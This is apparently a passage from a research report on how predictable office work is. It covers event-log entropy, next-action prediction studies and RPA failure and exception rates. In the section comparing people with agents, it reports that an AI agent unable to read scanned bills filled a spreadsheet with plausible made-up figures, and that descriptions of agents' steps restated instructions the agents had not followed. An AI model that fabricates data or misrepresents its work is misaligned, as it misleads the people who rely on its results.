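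The models look weaker when measured by macro-F1. On the paint company's orders, Weytjens and Weber report high accuracy but very low macro-F1, because the models learned to predict the dominant activities but not the rare ones. Across the logs, the language models were more accurate than the LSTMs but usually had lower macro-F1, so choosing between them on accuracy alone would often mean picking the one that is worse at rare steps. On the loan logs, however, the learned models improved on the simple count by more in macro-F1 than in accuracy, which suggests that some rare steps can be predicted from what happened earlier in the case.

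### Facts that the sequence leaves out

A bank decides on a loan by looking at the applicant's income and debts, so a forecaster given only activity names has to treat that decision as chance. In *Universal Multi-Modal Traceformer* (2026), Spaeh, Fang and colleagues at Celonis, a process-mining company, tested how much difference such facts make. They built a Transformer that takes numbers, categories and text attached to a case or an event as input, and ran it on 13 logs with and without this information.

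The extra facts raised accuracy from about 74% to 92% for the 2017 loan offers. Nearly all of the gain came from facts about the case as a whole, and the credit score was the decisive one. In one case, the program predicted with near certainty that the offer would be accepted. When Spaeh and colleagues replaced only the credit score with one from another case, the program predicted a refusal. Accuracy rose even more for Chicago food inspections, from 42% to 76%, and it rose from 60% to 76% for the 2013 IT incidents.

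The facts added little on other logs. Accuracy rose by at most two percentage points on the three travel and payment logs. On the building permit logs, it stayed the same for one municipality and fell from 54% to 49% for another. The permit logs have about 400 activities and more than 20 extra columns, but fewer than 900 training cases each, so the program could easily find accidental patterns.

Part of the gain from the credit score may come from hindsight. The log attaches the score to the whole case, so the program has it from the first step, even if the bank filled it in later. But the experiment shows that a step can look random in the sequence and still follow from a recorded fact. The loan-offer log was one of the five that Abb and colleagues examined, so their ceiling for it probably reflects missing information more than real chance.

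Other deciding facts aren't in any log, such as what a supplier said on the phone or what an attachment contained. Weytjens and Weber acknowledge that their logs may lack some of the information that explains what happened next. Prediction tests can't distinguish missing information from chance, but the difference matters a great deal to someone writing a plan. "If the score is below the limit, refuse" is an easy branch to write, even if nobody knows the score yet. A branch that depends on a phone call requires someone to make the call or a person to take over the case.

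### From single steps to whole cases

Small error rates add up over a whole case, as in the 200-step example in the first section. At 90% accuracy per step, and again assuming independent errors, a forecaster predicts all 20 steps of a path correctly in 12% of cases (0.9²⁰), so an agent that had to commit to a single guessed path would fail in nearly nine cases out of ten. Pfeiffer and colleagues add that programs trained to predict one step may be poor at forecasting further ahead, even if their single-step predictions are accurate.

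Entropy gives a better idea of how many paths are in play. For each prefix, one can calculate how uncertain the next activity is, in bits, and then average over all prefixes according to how often they occur. This average is the conditional entropy per step. Multiplying it by the number of steps in an average case gives the entropy of whole traces:

bits per case ≈ steps per case × bits per step.

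The toy log shows why this works. The uncertainty is 0.88 bits after the first activity and zero after each of the next two, so the average is 0.29 bits per step. Multiplying the average by three steps gives 0.88 bits, the same trace entropy calculated directly in the first section. With real logs the result is approximate, mainly because the published figures are rounded and leave out the uncertainty about the first activity.

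A process with H bits per case is as hard to guess as a choice between 2^H equally likely paths. The next table applies this to Weytjens and Weber's published figures for their seven logs.

| Log | Steps per case | Bits per step | Bits per case | Equally likely paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications, 2017 | 37.6 | 0.32 | 12.0 | about 4,000 |
| Building permits, 2015 | 45.6 | 0.25 | 11.4 | about 2,700 |
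| Loan applications, 2012 | 18.3 | 0.40 | 7.3 | about 160 |
| Travel permits, 2020 | 12.2 | 0.58 | 7.1 | about 140 |
| Paint company's orders | 5.9 | 0.75 | 4.4 | about 21 |
| Prepaid travel costs, 2020 | 8.8 | 0.47 | 4.1 | about 17 |
| Requests for payment, 2020 | 5.3 | 0.49 | 2.6 | about 6 |

The two logs with the least uncertainty per step have the most uncertainty per case. In the 2017 loan log, the next step was rarely very uncertain, but over nearly 38 steps the uncertainty adds up to the equivalent of about 4,000 equally likely paths. The paint company's orders are more than twice as uncertain at each step, but the cases are short, so the total is equivalent to only about 21 paths. The actual number of variants is much larger in both logs because rare paths add little to the entropy.

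These estimates are too low wherever data are sparse. A prefix that occurs once in the log has only one recorded continuation, so it adds no uncertainty to the estimate, even if other continuations were possible. The building permit log contains 201,243 prefixes, of which 168,344 are distinct. By the reasoning applied to one-off variants in the previous section, at least 135,445 prefixes, or two thirds of the 201,243, occurred only once. The estimate of 11.4 bits is also close to 12.1 bits, the maximum for a log with 4,411 cases, so it may reflect the size of the log more than how the permit offices work.

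Forecasting results for the permits support the same conclusion. If the uncertainty were 0.25 bits per step, always choosing the most likely activity would be right at least 87% of the time, because the error rate of the best guess is never more than half the entropy in bits. But Spaeh and colleagues achieved at best 53% and 54% accuracy in two of the municipalities, and Weytjens and Weber call their permit log intractable. Either the work is far less regular than 0.25 bits suggests, or the logs are too small for a program to learn the regularities. In both cases, it would be hard to write a plan from those logs.

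### Guessing a path and planning for several

A branching plan can cover a process with many equally likely paths, just as it can cover one with many variants. Suppose a loan process contains 12 independent yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has sent a payslip, and each answer is equally likely. The process then has 12 bits of entropy and 4,096 possible paths, about as many as the estimate for the 2017 loans. A forecaster would almost never guess the whole path, but a plan with 12 conditions would handle every case. The entropy figure doesn't show whether the real loans are like this, or whether their uncertainty comes from thousands of special circumstances that have little in common.

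Accuracy has a similar limitation because it scores only the model's top guess. In another of their simulations, Pfeiffer and colleagues used a process in which five activities can happen in any order. On prefixes it had not seen before, the LSTM predicted the next of these activities correctly only 53% of the time. But in one case, after one of the five was done, it gave each of the remaining four a probability between 22% and 30%, and almost no probability to any other activity. It had in effect correctly listed the possible next steps, which a planner needs and the 53% accuracy does not show.

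The opposite mistake, assuming that low entropy makes a plan safe, is more dangerous for a plan-constrained agent. An invoice process could be fully predictable except that one case in 100 takes a turn the company's plan has no branch for. That turn would add only 0.08 bits to the entropy of a case, but the plan would fail every time it came up. If the turn is a request to pay a second time, that case may cost the company more than any of the other 99.

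## Recordings of people at their screens

The logs in the last two sections record business steps but leave out the menus, windows and web pages that an agent has to use. Studying work at this level requires recording the worker's screen. Van der Aalst describes commercial task mining software that logs what people do in particular applications, often takes screenshots, and uses text recognition to make them searchable. He likens these recorders to spyware. Linking the recordings to business records is difficult because clicks aren't recorded with an identifier such as an invoice number.

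### Typed commands

Researchers began with typed commands, which are simpler to record. Users of the Unix operating system type commands such as "cd" to move to another folder or "ls" to list the files in a folder. Greenberg and Witten's *How Users Repeat Their Actions on Computers* (1988) drew on months of such data to design better history tools, which let people call up an earlier command instead of retyping it. Tauscher and Greenberg's *Revisitation Patterns in World Wide Web Navigation* (1997) cites a finding from this line of research that 75% of command lines repeated one the same person had entered before. The repeat rate was 57% for telephone numbers dialled and 50% for lookups in a technical manual.

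Predicting which command a person will repeat next is much harder. Davison and Hirsh (1998), in *Predicting Sequences of User Actions*, collected over 168,000 commands from 77 people, most of them undergraduates in an Internet programming course. The average person entered over 2,000 commands in two to six months but used only 77 different ones, and just 8.4% of the entries had not appeared earlier in that person's record. Yet the best program guessed the next command correctly only 39.9% of the time, or almost 75% of the time when allowed five guesses.

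The program keeps a table with a row for each command, listing how likely every other command is to follow it. Whenever someone types "ls" after "cd", the program multiplies all the probabilities in the "cd" row by 0.8, then adds 0.2 to the probability for "ls". Recent commands therefore count for more. After ten more updates to the row, each observation has 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its original weight.

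Davison and Hirsh also tried starting each person's table with the average of everyone else's, but this did not improve accuracy. Since most of these people were taking the same course, the regularities probably came more from personal habit than from the work. That would make it hard to write a plan for one person's job by watching another person do it.

These figures also leave out a command's arguments, the words after it that specify what it applies to, which matter most for safety. Davison and Hirsh ignored arguments, so their program might predict "kill", which stops a running program, but not which program the user wanted to stop.

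### Visited pages

Tauscher and Greenberg modified a web browser to record the pages that 23 experienced users visited over about six weeks. On average, 58% of visits were to pages the person had already seen. They found a similar rate, 61%, in older data from 55 people. But each person kept visiting new pages at a roughly steady rate, and 60% of pages received only one visit. People visited new pages because, for example, their needs changed or a colleague recommended something.

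Most revisits were to pages the person had just seen. The next page had a 39% chance of being one of the last six and a 19% chance of being the one immediately before the current page, mainly because people pressed the Back button. *Large Scale Analysis of Web Revisitation Patterns* (Adar, Teevan and Dumais, 2008), a much larger study of 612,000 users, distinguished four patterns of revisiting, which differed in the kinds of pages involved and how people behaved on them.

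People often returned to the same pages but seldom repeated the same path through them. Tauscher and Greenberg found that repeated sequences of pages were mostly short and occurred about twice on average, the minimum for a repetition. Some paths still had a simple structure. For example, a person might open a central page, follow a link to a new page, go back and follow the next link. A plan could cover this with one loop, as with the paint company's receipts, but its author would not know in advance what the new pages contained.

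### From an entropy rate to a ceiling on accuracy

*Web Routineness and Limits of Predictability* (Kulshrestha, Oliveira and colleagues, 2020) calculates an upper limit on how accurately any program can predict a person's browsing if it knows only which sites the person has visited and in what order.

Kulshrestha and colleagues first estimated the entropy rate, which is the uncertainty about the next site that remains after accounting for patterns in the earlier sequence. If someone always alternates between an email site and Facebook, each site accounts for half the visits, so the visit counts alone give an entropy of 1 bit. But the entropy rate is zero, because the current site determines the next one. They estimated the rate with a method from file compression, which works because a sequence with more repetition can be stored in fewer bits.

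A result called Fano's inequality turns this rate into a limit on accuracy. If S is the entropy rate, N the number of different sites the person visits and Π the highest possible accuracy, then

S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1),

where H(Π) = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π).

The right-hand side is the most uncertainty that can remain when a forecaster is right with probability Π. Not knowing whether a guess is right accounts for H(Π) bits. If the guess is wrong, not knowing which of the other N − 1 sites is correct adds at most log₂(N − 1) bits.

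For example, suppose a person uses 65 sites and has an entropy rate of 2 bits. An accuracy of 79% gives 0.74 + 0.21 × 6, which is 2.00 bits, so the ceiling is 79%. At 90% accuracy, the right-hand side is only 1.07 bits, too little to account for the person's 2 bits of uncertainty.

The best achievable accuracy may be far below this ceiling. If the person chose at random among four equally likely sites at every step, the entropy rate would also be 2 bits, but the best guess would be right only 25% of the time. To reach 79%, one site would need a 79% probability at each step, and the other 64 would need to be equally likely.

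Kulshrestha and colleagues applied the method to a month of browsing by 1,455 people in Germany who had agreed to install tracking software. The average ceiling was 85% for predicting which site a person would use most in the next minute in which they browsed. That figure is high partly because people often stay on the same site. For predicting the next *different* site, the ceiling was about 69%, or 59% when the sequence included only the main site of each minute. Kulshrestha and colleagues note that earlier prediction programs had achieved accuracies in line with these limits, though on different data.

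An agent needs more detail than the name of a site, but the ceiling was lower for individual pages than for whole sites. These people visited 2.9 million different pages on fewer than 49,000 sites. However, a program that could also read the person's email might exceed the ceiling, just as the credit score improved forecasts of loan offers.

### Clinicians' clicks and phone screens

Hospitals have some of the most detailed records of people using software at work. US law requires electronic health record systems to log who looks at patient data, and these audit logs record actions click by click. *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage* includes a sample log that lists a worker, a patient, an action and a time in each row. In just under eight minutes one night in 2020, a clinician saved data to a patient's flowsheet, opened two tabs of the chart, looked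 at the history, copied flowsheet data forward and opened the medications tab. The rows don't show what the clinician read on each tab or why they opened the next one.

*Autoregressive Language Models For Estimating the Entropy of Epic EHR Audit Logs* (2023) describes language models trained on such sequences to predict the next action, and proposes their cross-entropy as a measure of how complex a clinician's workflow is. Cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the action that came next. If the model gives every correct action a probability of one in eight, the cross-entropy is 3 bits. Cross-entropy is never lower than the true entropy rate, but it can be high either because the work is irregular or because the model is poor.

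Researchers also use these logs to learn about physicians and patients. *Clinical Audit Logs as Multi-Axial Traces of Care Delivery* (2026) lists earlier studies that used them to predict physician burnout and which patients would go home the next day. A sequence of clicks can help with such predictions even if the next click is hard to guess.

More recent projects predict actions from images of the screen. *ScreenLLM* (2025) describes a system that picks out the frames of a recording where the interface changes, turns them into a short text description, and uses this to predict the user's next action. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) tested prediction over a month, though on phones rather than office computers. They had an AI model describe what 20 people were doing in 1.9 million screenshots, which produced about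 360,000 actions of around 15 seconds each.

For each person, Shaikh and colleagues trained a model on the first two weeks and tested it on the fourth. The model used the last 16 actions and stored notes on the person's earlier behaviour to predict the next eight actions, or about two minutes of use. A second AI model scored each prediction from 0 to 1 for similarity to what the person did. In total, 17.1% of predictions scored at least 0.5, which the researchers counted as a good match. Among the 10% of predictions with the highest confidence, 25.9% were good matches.

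A score of 0.5 is a fairly generous standard. In one example, a researcher switches between a cricket match and charts from an experiment. A prediction that includes both, but then has the researcher move on to a recommended video and its comments, scores 0.52. That might be good enough for a program that offers help, but an agent limited to those eight actions would not get the work done.

Shaikh and colleagues also let the model make 20 predictions for each situation. At least one was a good match in 36.3% of situations. Scoring 20 predictions comes closer to testing a branching plan than scoring a single one does.

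Office work may be easier to predict than this, because people often pick up their phones without a particular task in mind, whereas an agent starts with a request. Errors in the descriptions also made the test harder. When Shaikh and colleagues checked their labelling method on desktop recordings, descriptions based on screenshots alone scored only 0.60 against descriptions written by people. As with the Unix commands, training on a person's own history helped. Models trained this way scored 39% higher than the best alternative, while a model trained on other people scored only 13% higher.

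### Finding routines in a stream of clicks

A company that wants to automate screen work can look for the parts that repeat and doesn't have to predict everything its employees do. Leno, Augusto and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Candidate Routines for Robotic Process Automation From Unsegmented UI Logs*, developed a way to find these parts when nobody has marked where each task begins and ends.

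In an example from Leno and colleagues, a clerk clicks "New Record", enters a name, a date and a phone number, and clicks "Submit". The clerk then enters a second person's details but leaves the name until last. In the raw recording, almost every action is unique because the values differ. The researchers therefore remove the values and keep the location, so that typing either name becomes "edit the Full Name field".

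The program then builds a graph of which actions directly followed which. Because the clerk clicks "New Record" again after "Submit", the graph contains a loop, and the program marks a boundary between two tasks where the loop returns to its start. It cuts the recording at these boundaries and searches the pieces for sequences that recur in the same order. It allows other actions in between, so it can still find the routine if an employee answers an email halfway through. Where candidates overlap, the program keeps the best one, removes its occurrences and searches again. It got the best results when it favoured long sequences with few interruptions.

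Other researchers have extended the method. *Accurate and Noise-Tolerant Extraction of Routine Logs in Robotic Process Automation* (2025) describes a program that groups all executions of each kind of routine into a separate log, so that ordinary process-discovery algorithms can map it. *Discovering Executable Routine Specifications From User Interaction Logs* (2021) adds a check on whether a frequent routine can be automated, then generates instructions for a software robot. The check matters because a clerk may fill in the same field every time but need judgement to decide what goes in it.

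Leno and colleagues tested their method on nine artificial logs and on recordings of two data-entry tasks. One of the researchers had performed each task 50 times under strict guidelines. The routines the method found covered at least 90% of the recorded actions in every test but one, where they covered 86%. But when the team interleaved the two data-entry tasks, as if someone were switching between them, the method merged each pair of tasks into one segment, so it found 50 segments instead of 100.

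They also had recordings of real work by two University of Melbourne employees, who processed scholarship applications in their usual way. From the first recording, the program extracted two main routines, one for entering an application and one for reporting a possible duplicate, and three variations. The employee confirmed that they were correct. From the second, it extracted no correct routine, because that employee kept switching between worksheets just to look at them. The two employees were doing the same task, so the second one's work may have been just as repetitive. A plan for an agent could let it look at any of the worksheets whenever it needed to.

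The real recordings show that the method can find genuine routines, but Leno and colleagues don't report what share of the recorded work was routine. The 90% figure can't be used to estimate how much of an office's screen work is routine, because the artificial and staged logs contained little besides the routines.

### People and agents on the same tasks

If people's clicks vary this much, a recording of one person may be a poor guide for another person, let alone for an agent. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared people with AI agents on 16 tasks, such as checking attendance data and designing a company's landing page. They hired three freelancers for each task, which gave 48 recordings of people, and collected 64 recordings from four agents.

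The average human recording contained 5,831 raw actions, or 981 after merging consecutive keystrokes and scrolls. Wang and colleagues split each recording where the screen changed sharply, then used a language model to merge related pieces into steps and describe the purpose of each. For instance, "adjust column width" and "bold header row" became part of a single formatting step. They matched the steps in pairs of recordings with a language model and corrected the results by hand.

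| Recordings compared | Steps that matched |
|---|---|
| People working without AI, with each other | 84.0% |
| People who used AI for particular steps, with people who didn't use it | 76.8% |
| People who had AI do the whole task, with people who didn't use it | 40.3% |
| People and agents | 83.0% |
| Agents and people who wrote programs, at a finer level | 34.9% |
| Agents and people who didn't write programs, at a finer level | 7.1% |

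At the level of broad steps, agents resembled people about as much as people resembled each other, and 99.8% of the matched steps came in the same order. The similarity largely disappeared in how they carried out each step. The agents wrote programs for nearly everything, even to design logos and slides, while people mostly used applications such as Excel and PowerPoint. A plan of broad steps could therefore suit either a person or an agent, but a recording of a person's clicks would seldom match what an agent does.

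The 83% probably overstates the agreement. The instructions often laid out the order of work, for example by asking for the data to be cleaned and analysed before the slides were made. Wang and colleagues also found that the descriptions of agents' steps often restated the instructions, even when the agent had done something else. In one task, an agent that couldn't read scanned bills filled a spreadsheet with plausible made-up figures. The description of that step could still match the description for a person who had read the bills. The agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower than people's.

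In two follow-up tests, Wang and colleagues gave an agent a human workflow to follow. The workflow helped with the bills, which the agent then read one by one and entered correctly. It didn't help an agent that was stuck looking for files, probably because that agent already knew the steps but couldn't carry them out. Once a person had found the files, the agent completed the analysis correctly.

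### Repeated commands and repeated tasks

The high repetition rates in the older studies are for single actions and reveal little about whether whole tasks repeat. *Investigations into history tools for user support* searched Unix sessions for extended periods in which someone kept returning to a small group of commands, as they might during a recurring task. It found such periods in only 31% of sessions, although people repeated individual commands in 75% of them. Someone may type "cd" and "ls" all day while doing a dozen unrelated jobs. A clerk may also enter the same kind of record 50 times and rarely click in exactly the same order.

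To find out how often whole tasks repeat, researchers would need long recordings of ordinary office work, with some indication of what each person was trying to do. Few such recordings are public. Gharehyazie, Zhou and Neamtiu analysed more than a million Unix commands from 263 users, drawn from three collections. By contrast, the two real recordings that Leno and colleagues published contain 1,202 actions in total. Wang and colleagues recorded many more, but their freelancers were doing assigned tasks, without the interruptions and half-finished jobs of a normal working day.

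Shaikh and colleagues attribute the scarcity partly to the cost of collecting such data. They have released their recording and labelling software, which companies could run on their own computers. But screenshots from an accounts department would show customers' names, bank details and private messages, so a company that made recordings would have good reason not to publish them.

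## Software robots in service: failure and exception rates

An RPA script follows a plan fixed in advance, so running it on live cases tests how much of the work such a plan can handle. The results should therefore be better evidence of predictability than logs or prediction scores. But the usual RPA figures cover whole projects, which can fail for reasons unrelated to how predictable the work was. Failure and exception rates per case are more useful but harder to find.

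### How a script runs and where it stops

At each step, a script finds an element on the screen, acts on it and checks a rule. The first two parts are easiest to see in tools for testing websites, which record what someone does in a browser and replay it later. In *Why Do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?*, Hammoudi (2016) explains that each recorded command has an action, a locator that identifies the element, and a value if there is something to enter. To fill in a first name, the action might be "type", the locator "the element whose id is firstname", and the value "John". A locator can use the element's name in the page's code, the text a user sees, or the element's position, such as the fifth input box in the form.

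A script that does office work also needs rules and a list of cases. The script that Schulz and colleagues built for the Brazilian breast clinic reads a spreadsheet of patients marked as pending, logs in to the laboratory's portal once, and searches for each patient by name. It picks exams by date and by keywords in their titles. Because the titles are unreliable, it then opens each report and looks for phrases that identify it as a letter about an operation. To save the report, it tries four methods in a fixed order until one works. The last is to print the page as a PDF. If a report is missing or the script can't extract it, the script logs the problem for a person to deal with later and continues down the list.

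RPA developers commonly divide the problems a script meets into business exceptions and system exceptions. In a business exception, the case doesn't fit the rules, as when an invoice has no purchase order. In a system exception, the software doesn't respond as expected, perhaps because a page is slow to load or a button has a new name. Trying again a minute later may solve a system exception, but it won't produce a missing purchase order. (This use of "exception" is looser than the one in the rest of the report. A script that recognises a missing order and passes the case to a clerk has provided for the situation, if only by escalating it.)

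The clinic's script encountered both kinds of exception. The four patients with no registration at the laboratory were business exceptions, and neither the script nor the AI agent could do anything about them. The system exception was harder to notice because the script kept running and saved documents it should not have saved. The portal's pages contain frames, which are pages within the page, and the script chose the largest one, assuming it held the report. Sometimes the report was in a different frame, or the right frame was still loading. The developers first thought the cause was the browser window's size on their cloud server, and found the real cause only when they went through the logs. After they corrected the choice of frame, the problem did not return in tests.

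*Five design principles to help build confidence in RPA*, by the accounting and consulting firm EY, gives a similar example from an investment bank. A robot was supposed to email customers a confirmation of their trades at the end of each day, but the email address fields were empty. EY mentions that some companies now run "supervisory bots" to watch the other robots and raise an alarm. A script's exception queue includes only the problems the script could recognise, so the number of cases in it is a minimum.

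### The claim that 30 to 50% of projects fail

The most widely repeated statistic about RPA is that 30 to 50% of projects fail. It comes from EY's *Get ready for robots* (2016), a brochure about common mistakes, which said the firm had seen "as many as 30 to 50% of initial RPA projects fail". The brochure doesn't give the number of projects, the period or the definition of failure. EY was also selling the kind of help the brochure recommended. It wrote that companies often called it in after a first attempt had failed, so the failure rate it saw was probably higher than in a random sample.

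Three years later, an EY tax bulletin of November 2019, *Five design principles to help build confidence in robotic process automation implementations*, presented the figure as a research finding. It attributed the figure to "an EY study" and dropped the words "as many as". TechBeacon's *4 robotic process automation project fails to avoid* and Mallik's *Why do RPA initiatives fail and some tips to avoid failures* then dated the study to 2019. ISG's *Automation* omits EY's name and attributes a failure rate of up to 50% to "some studies". Cox, who runs a company whose software passes robots' failed cases back to people, turned the figure into a prediction in *Why initial RPA projects fail… & how to succeed*.

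The figure also appears in the academic literature. *How to conduct successful business process automation projects?* (Schlegel, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives a failure rate of roughly 30 to 50% for *all* RPA projects, citing a 2019 work by other writers. This version omits the word "initial", although a company's first attempt is presumably more likely to fail than its tenth. EY may have carried out a separate study in 2019, but the range is the same as in the brochure, and none of these texts describes a sample or a method.

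### Why the projects failed

Even if the figure were accurate, most of the causes EY lists have little to do with unpredictable work. Seven of the ten concern management, skills or equipment, such as leaving the project to the IT department, having no business case, using slow software development methods, or forgetting to set up the computers the robots run on. An eighth is that companies expect too much of RPA alone, when many processes begin with a phone call or a piece of paper.

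The remaining two are choosing a highly complex process and trying to automate too much of a process. EY suggests automating the 70% of a process that has the lowest value and leaving the rest to people. It estimates that automating that much of a simple process takes two to four weeks, and that automating the other 30% can double the time because it often involves "convoluted exception handling". This is also consultants' experience without published data, but it fits the event logs, which contain many uncommon paths that each cover only a few cases.

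Another popular statistic is that only 3% of organisations have "scaled" RPA. It comes from a 2017 survey, Deloitte's *The robots are ready. Are you?*, and means that they had 50 or more robots. Cox gives the number of respondents as 478, but Deloitte's own chart is based on 424. About half of them had started using RPA at all, so the share among users was nearer 6%. This isn't a failure rate either, since a company with ten robots that work perfectly counts as not having scaled. In the same survey, organisations that had put RPA into service reported that it paid for itself in about a year, and at least 85% said it met or exceeded their expectations on accuracy and compliance. (Only 32 people answered that question.)

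The share of organisations with more than 50 automations rose in Deloitte's later surveys, from 4% in 2018 to 8% in 2019 and then 13%, according to ITPro's *Almost three-quarters of businesses now use automation technologies*. Deloitte's *Automation with intelligence* names process fragmentation as the main barrier in the 2019 survey. *Number of organisations scaling automation doubles in 2019* describes fragmentation as people handling everyday processes in a wide range of ways, and reports that 36% of respondents chose it, compared with 17% for IT readiness. Fragmentation is close to what variant counts measure, so this is some evidence that irregular work holds RPA back. But the survey records executives' opinions about barriers, and nobody checked those opinions against the work itself.

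At a global bank described in McKinsey's *How to avoid the three common execution pitfalls that derail automation programs*, the estimate of the value that RPA could capture in the first year fell from 80% to 50%, then to 30%, and to less than 10% once development had started. McKinsey doesn't say what these are percentages of, or how much each cause contributed to the fall. Among the reasons that projects in general disappoint, it lists poor input data, too many variations between clients, and "off script" procedures that don't come up in a quick demonstration of the process.

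In the other, clearer case, a professional-services firm wanted to automate the work of 20 people who entered transactions by hand, and expected to save 60% of the cost of employing them. It then found that they served hundreds of customers who all wanted their transactions handled differently, and that they used more than five input systems with different formats. The robot had hundreds of variations and still needed people at several points, so the firm abandoned it and had its IT department connect the systems directly. Someone could in principle have foreseen and listed every situation the robot had to handle, since the person who served each customer presumably knew that customer's rules, but the list was too long to be worth maintaining.

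Much of this complexity is hard to see beforehand because people deal with it without noticing. In *How to develop an RPA program that actually works*, Yadav (2018) describes a customer listed as "Jon" in one system and "Jonathan" in another. A clerk might match the two without thinking, but a robot typically can't. Yadav, a consultant at Deloitte Australia, writes that companies select processes by how easy they are for people, then discover new situations during testing. At least half of his firm's RPA projects had their estimates revised within four weeks, usually to higher costs and smaller benefits. Like the other consultancy figures, this is weak evidence for any particular rate, but somewhat better evidence that people who know a job well can leave out a lot when they describe it.

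Schlegel and colleagues reviewed 29 publications and interviewed ten practitioners of robotic process automation. They found many human, organisational and technical factors behind success and failure, from employees' fear of losing their jobs to badly chosen software. Their method could not show how common each factor is. All ten interviewees considered clear goals, training and winning over colleagues important, which again suggests that many failed projects would have failed even if the work had been perfectly regular.

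### Rates per case

The straight-through processing rate, the share of cases that software completes without human involvement, is more useful for planning. Van der Aalst traces the term "straight-through processing" to the mid-1990s, when people used it to express the hope that software would replace workers in repetitive tasks. The rate can be calculated for settling securities trades, paying medical claims or handling invoices, but the result depends on what the firm counts.

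Suppose 100 invoices arrive and 20 go to a clerk because they are on paper. The robot finishes 76 of the other 80. The straight-through rate is 95% of the robot's cases but 76% of all invoices. If a manager also has to approve every payment with one click, the rate is arguably zero. If the robot pays three invoices to the wrong supplier, they still count as straight-through.

The share of *steps* a company has automated is different from the share of cases completed without a person. McKinsey describes a North American bank that redesigned its financial reporting, removed an approval cycle and several handovers between teams, and then automated 70% of the steps. The work then took six to eight days instead of 12 to 15. But if every case needs at least one of the remaining steps, someone has to be available for each case. Schlegel and colleagues point out that a fast robot saves little time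 overall if cases then wait for a person to make a decision.

The clinic's script is one of the few examples published in enough detail to calculate a rate. It ran through all 69 patients twice, a week apart, for a total of 138 patient runs. Eight runs could not succeed because the patients were not registered. In the other 130, or 94% of all runs, the script collected every report it should have. It also saved five documents it shouldn't have. If each came from a different run, 125 of the 138 runs, or 91%, were complete and free of mistakes. The task was a simple lookup on one website whose layout did not change during the test, and the developers had already adapted the script to the site's quirks.

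EY notes that a robot more often than not handles only part of a process. If a case must pass through five robots, each of which completes 94% of its cases, and exceptions are independent, about 73% of cases get through all five (0.94⁵). In practice, the same awkward cases may cause exceptions at several robots, in which case more than 73% would get through.

EY also claims to have achieved nearly 100% straight-through processing by combining robots with online forms designed for them, but it doesn't publish the figures. The forms could do this by rejecting requests that lack, for example, an order number, so that the customer has to find the number before the case reaches the robot. The customer then handles the exception instead of the company's staff, and may find it just as much trouble.

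A high overall rate can also hide work that the plan doesn't suit, such as the paint company's service purchases, where invoiced amounts often didn't match the order. A company that tracked only the overall rate might conclude that a rule for stopping mismatched invoices was working well, even while the people who handle services spent their days on its exceptions.

### How often changes to a website break scripts

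System exceptions are easier to study than business exceptions, because researchers can replay a script on successive versions of the same software. Hammoudi did this with eight open-source web applications, including the publishing system Joomla. She wrote tests for the first version of each application and ran them on each later version in turn, recording what broke and repairing the tests before moving on. She found 1,065 breakages across 453 versions.

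| What the breakage involved | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Locators | 73.6% | A field's id changes from "firstname" to "Firstname" |
| Values | 15.2% | A form has a new required field |
| Pop-up boxes | 5.0% | A thank-you message appears after the user submits a form |
| Page reloading | 3.6% | A click now reloads the page, and the script doesn't wait |
| Session times | 2.6% | The site logs an inactive user out sooner |

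Hammoudi doesn't report a rate per test, but a rough one can be calculated from her tables. Each application ended with 36 to 57 tests. Multiplying that number by the application's number of updates, then adding the results, gives about 21,800 occasions on which a test could have broken, so there was roughly one breakage for every 20 tests at each update. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because early versions had fewer tests. On the other hand, she counted each cause separately, so one test could account for several breakages.

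Office robots that work through web pages have the same weakness as these research tests. *Leveraging Flexible Tree Matching to Repair Broken Locators in Web Automation Scripts* (Brisset, Rouvoy and colleagues, 2021) groups these robots with website tests and web crawlers as programs that depend on a page's underlying code, and names locators as the major cause of breakage. An imperceptible change to a site can alter that code considerably. One remedy is to find each element in several ways at once. *Using Multi-Locators to Increase the Robustness of Web Test Cases* (Leotta, Stocco and colleagues, 2015) found that this left about 30% fewer broken locators than the best single method on six applications, and added at most 3% to the running time.

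A person using the site would not notice that "firstname" had gained a capital letter, and neither would an AI agent that works from the image on the screen. Such an agent would still avoid fewer than three quarters of the breakages, because Hammoudi classified them by what went wrong in the test. Locator problems include both renamed buttons and missing ones, and an agent can click only the renamed ones. In another 12% of breakages, a form required something it had not required before, or an option had gone from a drop-down list. An agent would see the new field but would still have to know what to put in it. The script's failure would look like a system exception, although the company may have changed its rules as well as its screens.

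Testing in advance catches system exceptions better than business exceptions. One practitioner whom Schlegel and colleagues interviewed said that a test system should match the live one exactly in configuration and differ only in its data. That is a sensible way to find system exceptions before a robot goes into service. But business exceptions come from the data, and a test system full of tidy sample invoices won't include one from a supplier who bills in the wrong currency, however accurately it reproduces the screens.

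### Frequent, middling and rare work

Van der Aalst proposes dividing work by how often each kind occurs. The most frequent and standardised work should be built into the information system itself, so that neither people nor robots have to operate the screens. RPA is for a middle group of simple tasks that are fairly frequent, but not frequent enough to justify changing the underlying systems, such as copying addresses from one program to another when connecting the two would cost too much. People should keep doing the rest.

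Cost mostly determines the boundary between the first two groups. McKinsey's professional-services firm moved from one to the other when it gave up on its robot and connected the systems instead. Van der Aalst gives reasons beyond cost for leaving rare situations to people rather than robots. These situations occur too seldom for anyone to learn from the data how people handle them, and the decision may depend on context that no system records, including informal conversations. He therefore calls trying to automate them pointless.

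He also admits that this division oversimplifies. People must still do some frequent work because it involves handling a physical product or because regulations require human approval. Other frequent behaviour is undesirable, and automating it would make it permanent. Frequency also depends on how the work is described. In the hospital and loan logs, rare paths consisted of common steps, so a robot might do most of the steps in a case that is unusual as a whole.

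### Whether AI agents can take over the rare work

Language models could automate some of the work that software robots leave to people, since they can follow instructions in ordinary language and don't need many earlier examples. *Task-Level AI Readiness Assessment for Business Process Management* (2026) argues that they make RPA's division of tasks into automatable and non-automatable obsolete, because an agent can attempt almost any task, with varying success. Whether people should still handle the rare work then depends on how often the agent succeeds and how much harm a failure does.

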